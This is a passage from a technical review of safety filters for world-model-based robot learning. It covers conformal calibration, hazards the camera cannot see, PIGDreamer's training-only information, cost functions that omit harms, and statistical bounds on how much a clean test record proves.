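where err_t is 1 if the last error was outside the sphere and 0 otherwise, and η sets the speed of adjustment. A lower α_t makes the next sphere larger. With α at 0.1 and η at 0.05, one miss lowers α_t by 0.045 and one success raises it by 0.005, so nine successes balance one miss. Over T steps, the share of misses differs from 10 per cent by at most 19/T. It could therefore be as high as 29 per cent after 100 steps, but no higher than about 12 per cent after 1,000.

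This calibration guarantee holds even if conditions change, which is unusual. But Cao and Bansal cap the radius, because a very large sphere would include physically meaningless states. They set the cap from earlier recordings, and the guarantee for the capped version assumes that the new drive is statistically like those recordings, which may not be true on a slippery road. The guarantee also limits the rate of prediction errors rather than crashes, and the one step in ten that falls outside the sphere could be the step before a collision.

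Cao and Bansal report significantly fewer failures than earlier latent safety filters in simulation and on hardware, with little loss of task performance. However, their method needs some warning before a failure. The slippery car could recover because it began to slide before it reached the obstacle. If a brake line bursts the first time the driver presses hard, the filter has nothing to learn from beforehand.

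### Hazards that the camera does not show

More data from the same camera won't help if the camera can't detect the danger. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested this with a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The robot had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. With a colour camera alone, its safety filter let the wax overheat in 85 per cent of trials. When the researchers added an infrared camera for both training and operation, the filter succeeded in all 20 trials.

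They measured how much an image reveals about danger with

$$1-\frac{H(Y|X)}{H(Y)}.$$

H(Y) is the uncertainty about whether the wax is too hot, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty left after seeing the image. The result was 0.22 for the colour camera and 0.80 for the infrared one. Ordinary accuracy hid much of this difference. A simple classifier using the colour images was right 87 per cent of the time, mainly because most images were safe. When the safe and unsafe groups were given equal weight, its accuracy was 63 per cent, not far above guessing. The test set was very small, but these figures illustrate why a good overall score can be misleading.

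The colour-camera model also predicted overheating when the robot was lifting the pan to safety. This may help explain why the filter failed, because a filter can't learn that lifting helps if the model predicts that the wax will burn whether or not the robot lifts the pan.

In a second experiment, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could detect a spill but not whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model put the chance of a spill below 20 per cent for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model with a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake only once.

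Kim and colleagues propose two remedies. Designers can use extra sensors during training, so that the model learns to connect faint visual signs with heat, and then remove the sensors. They can also use the model's record of missed failures to decide how cautious the robot should be. Both remedies made the robot safer and more conservative, even when it used only a colour camera.

A hazard can also reach the sensors and then disappear when the encoder compresses the image. Suppose 95 safe situations and 5 dangerous ones all produce the same latent state. A filter that receives only this state must block all 100 or allow all 100. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three ways to reduce this overlap: training a safety classifier on an existing latent state, including safety labels in the world model's training, and training a separate encoder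 only to recognise danger. The separate encoder had the least overlap, and its filter blocked the fewest safe actions and let the agent reach the most goals.

### PIGDreamer and information available only in training

*PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a SafeDreamer-like agent extra information during training. This information comes from the simulator and includes the exact positions of hazards, the robot's speed and other facts that its camera doesn't show directly. PIGDreamer trains one world model on camera images and another on these facts. In each imagined rollout, the policy chooses actions from the camera model's state, and both models predict the results of those actions for 15 steps. The critics use both predictions. Training also pushes the camera model's latent state towards one computed with the extra facts. After training, the agent keeps only the camera model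 and the policy.

Dongchi Huang and colleagues present a theorem to support their claim that agents without the extra information underestimate future risk, but their proof takes the maximum over actions for cost as well as for reward. Suppose a hazard is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and the agent must open one. If it chooses blindly, its expected cost is 0.5. The proof compares this with the cost of 1 for an agent that knows where the hazard is and tries to hit it. An agent that knows where the hazard is and tries to avoid it has a cost of 0, so for a careful agent the inequality is reversed. The rice experiment is better evidence that missing information can lead a model to underestimate danger.

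The results are also stronger for reward than for safety. The table shows averages over three tasks from Guard, a set of simulated robot tasks.

| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDreamer | 4.52 | 4.24 |
| PIGDreamer | 10.68 | 4.59 |

Reward rose by 136 per cent, but cost did not fall. Dongchi Huang and colleagues report nearly zero cost on Safety-Gymnasium, but their figures vary. In three separate comparisons on the Car robot's first Goal task, PIGDreamer's average cost was 0.43, 0.93 and 4.2, against a budget of 2. In the button-pressing task, which has moving obstacles, PIGDreamer did no better than SafeDreamer, and even an agent that could use the extra information while acting did not improve.

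Matching the two latent states contributed more to PIGDreamer's results than giving the critics extra information. This suggests that the agent mainly learned to extract more information from its camera images. Such training can teach a robot to recognise half-melted wax, but the robot still can't tell from an image whether an opaque bottle is full.

### Harms missing from the cost function

An agent with a perfect world model would still choose dangerous plans if its cost function left out the danger. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from underestimating a harm that the designers included. They note that a cost function that counts only collisions may omit excessive force, spills, dropped objects and moving too close to people. Under such a function, a car that passes a cyclist at high speed with 10 centimetres to spare has a cost of zero, and a more accurate world model would let the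 car plan such passes more reliably.

Few studies measure the gap between predicted and actual safety, partly because researchers usually test an agent with the same cost function they used to train it, so the results also miss any harm that function leaves out. The driving experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how a measure can conflict with safety. They score less braking as better, and their agent's average braking was 0.42 per cent, compared with 1.29 per cent for DreamerV3. Less braking may mean smoother driving, but it may also mean that the agent fails to slow down for danger.

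The best available remedy is to involve people who can recognise harms that the designers didn't list. ReQueST does this by having people label imagined behaviour. Wang and colleagues recommend requiring explicit safety margins, recording each type of harm separately and stating who or what decides whether an outcome is safe. A tester can find an omitted harm only by measuring something outside the agent's cost function.

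### How much a clean record proves

Real tests can catch all four problems, but they need to be numerous. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The infrared-equipped robot prevented overheating in all 20 trials, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. SafeDreamer's could be as high as 26 per cent, even though it reached its destination in all ten of its MetaDrive tests. To show that a car hits someone on fewer than one trip in a million, testers would need about three million trips without a collision, or about 4.7 million with one collision.

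The trials must also resemble the conditions of real use, and the policy must stay the same throughout. An agent that changes its policy after every episode completes only one trial of each policy. To combine these trials, designers would need reason to believe that each update changes the risk only slightly.

A computer can easily run a million imagined trials, but they measure the failure rate inside the model. Suppose that the real failure rate can exceed the model's rate by at most ε. After N imagined trials without a failure, the bound on the real rate is

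$$p_{\text{real}}\le\frac{3}{N}+\varepsilon .$$

With a million imagined trials and an ε of 0.01, the bound is 1.0003 per cent. A billion trials would still leave it just over 1 per cent. Designers therefore need to reduce ε, which imagined trials can't do.

Designers could estimate ε, the rate at which the model misses real failures, by checking its predictions against real trials. But if it misses none in n trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on ε is about 3/n, which is no better than the bound they would get by counting failures directly. Imagined trials help more when physics or another source of knowledge limits the model's error. If designers could show that real failures are at most ten times as common as imagined ones, a million imagined trials without a failure would reduce the upper bound on the real failure rate to 3 in 100,000.

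### What the benchmarks leave out

The usual tests in this field reveal little about rare disasters. Most set a budget for average cost, which allows disasters if they are rare enough. Assigning a higher cost to a disaster lowers the allowed rate but doesn't reduce it to zero. If a fatal crash costs 1,000 and the budget is 2 per trip, the agent is allowed one fatal crash every 500 trips. At a cost of 100,000, it is allowed one every 50,000 trips.

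Adding up different harms can also hide a change for the worse. Suppose an update reduces minor scrapes from 20 per episode to 5 but introduces a one in 1,000 chance of running someone over. If every contact counts as one unit of harm, the average falls by almost 15 units. Wang and colleagues say such a change is not a safety improvement and ask researchers to report severity and raw counts for each hazard.

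Simulated episodes also reset, so each one starts with an undamaged robot and unbroken vases, however the last one ended. The agent can learn from thousands of accidents without any of them affecting what it can do later. On a real robot, a collision may end the experiment or bend a joint so that the robot no longer moves as its world model predicts.

Few of the studies described so far counted violations on a real robot that was still learning. Recovery RL did so with three runs per method, SOOPER with five runs, and FOSP with 20 tests per figure. These experiments are valuable because a real robot can reveal errors that a simulator shares with the learned model, but they are far too small to measure the rate of a rare accident.

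The accidents that researchers do record are also hard to learn from. Wang and colleagues found that studies of world models often report prediction accuracy without showing which predictions changed a plan, while studies of behaviour report collisions without recording what the model had predicted. They recommend storing predictions, rejected plans, the chosen action and the result together. None of the tests they examined covered the whole path from the model's internal state to physical harm and recovery, including what happens after repeated updates.

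### Would better models be enough?

Many researchers expect better models and calibration to close much of the gap between predicted and actual safety. Liu and colleagues argue that the main problem is that the agent lacks an estimate of where its model is reliable. Without one, it explores familiar places or follows imagined rollouts that make no sense, so it collects poor data and its model stays poor. They want the agent to explore just beyond the region where its model is reliable. As the model improves in an area, the networks' predictions converge and the exploration bonus there falls, so the agent explores elsewhere.

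If a planner chooses a plan because the model wrongly predicts that it is safe, the agent tries the plan and the result corrects the model. This is a good answer to ordinary model exploitation, but it works best for errors that the agent can discover without serious harm. A robot can discover that it misjudged how fast it turns on carpet with almost no harm, but if the model wrongly predicts that a car can stop in time, the agent discovers the error through a collision.

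Cao and Bansal's filter partly protects against dangerous errors, since it becomes more cautious when smaller errors appear first. Kim and colleagues show that designers can sometimes identify a missing sensor before they deploy the robot. Neither method can correct a cost function that omits a harm. Calibration also cannot determine which of two possible worlds the agent is in when its past data are the same in both.

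Calibration also needs to hold for the plans the agent chooses. A model's predictions can be correct for 95 per cent of all plans, but the planner can still choose mostly from the other 5 per cent. Wang and colleagues recommend checking calibration separately for different hazards, levels of severity and distances into the future. They found few experiments that measured both a model's confidence about dangerous actions and the real risk of the plans the agent then selected.
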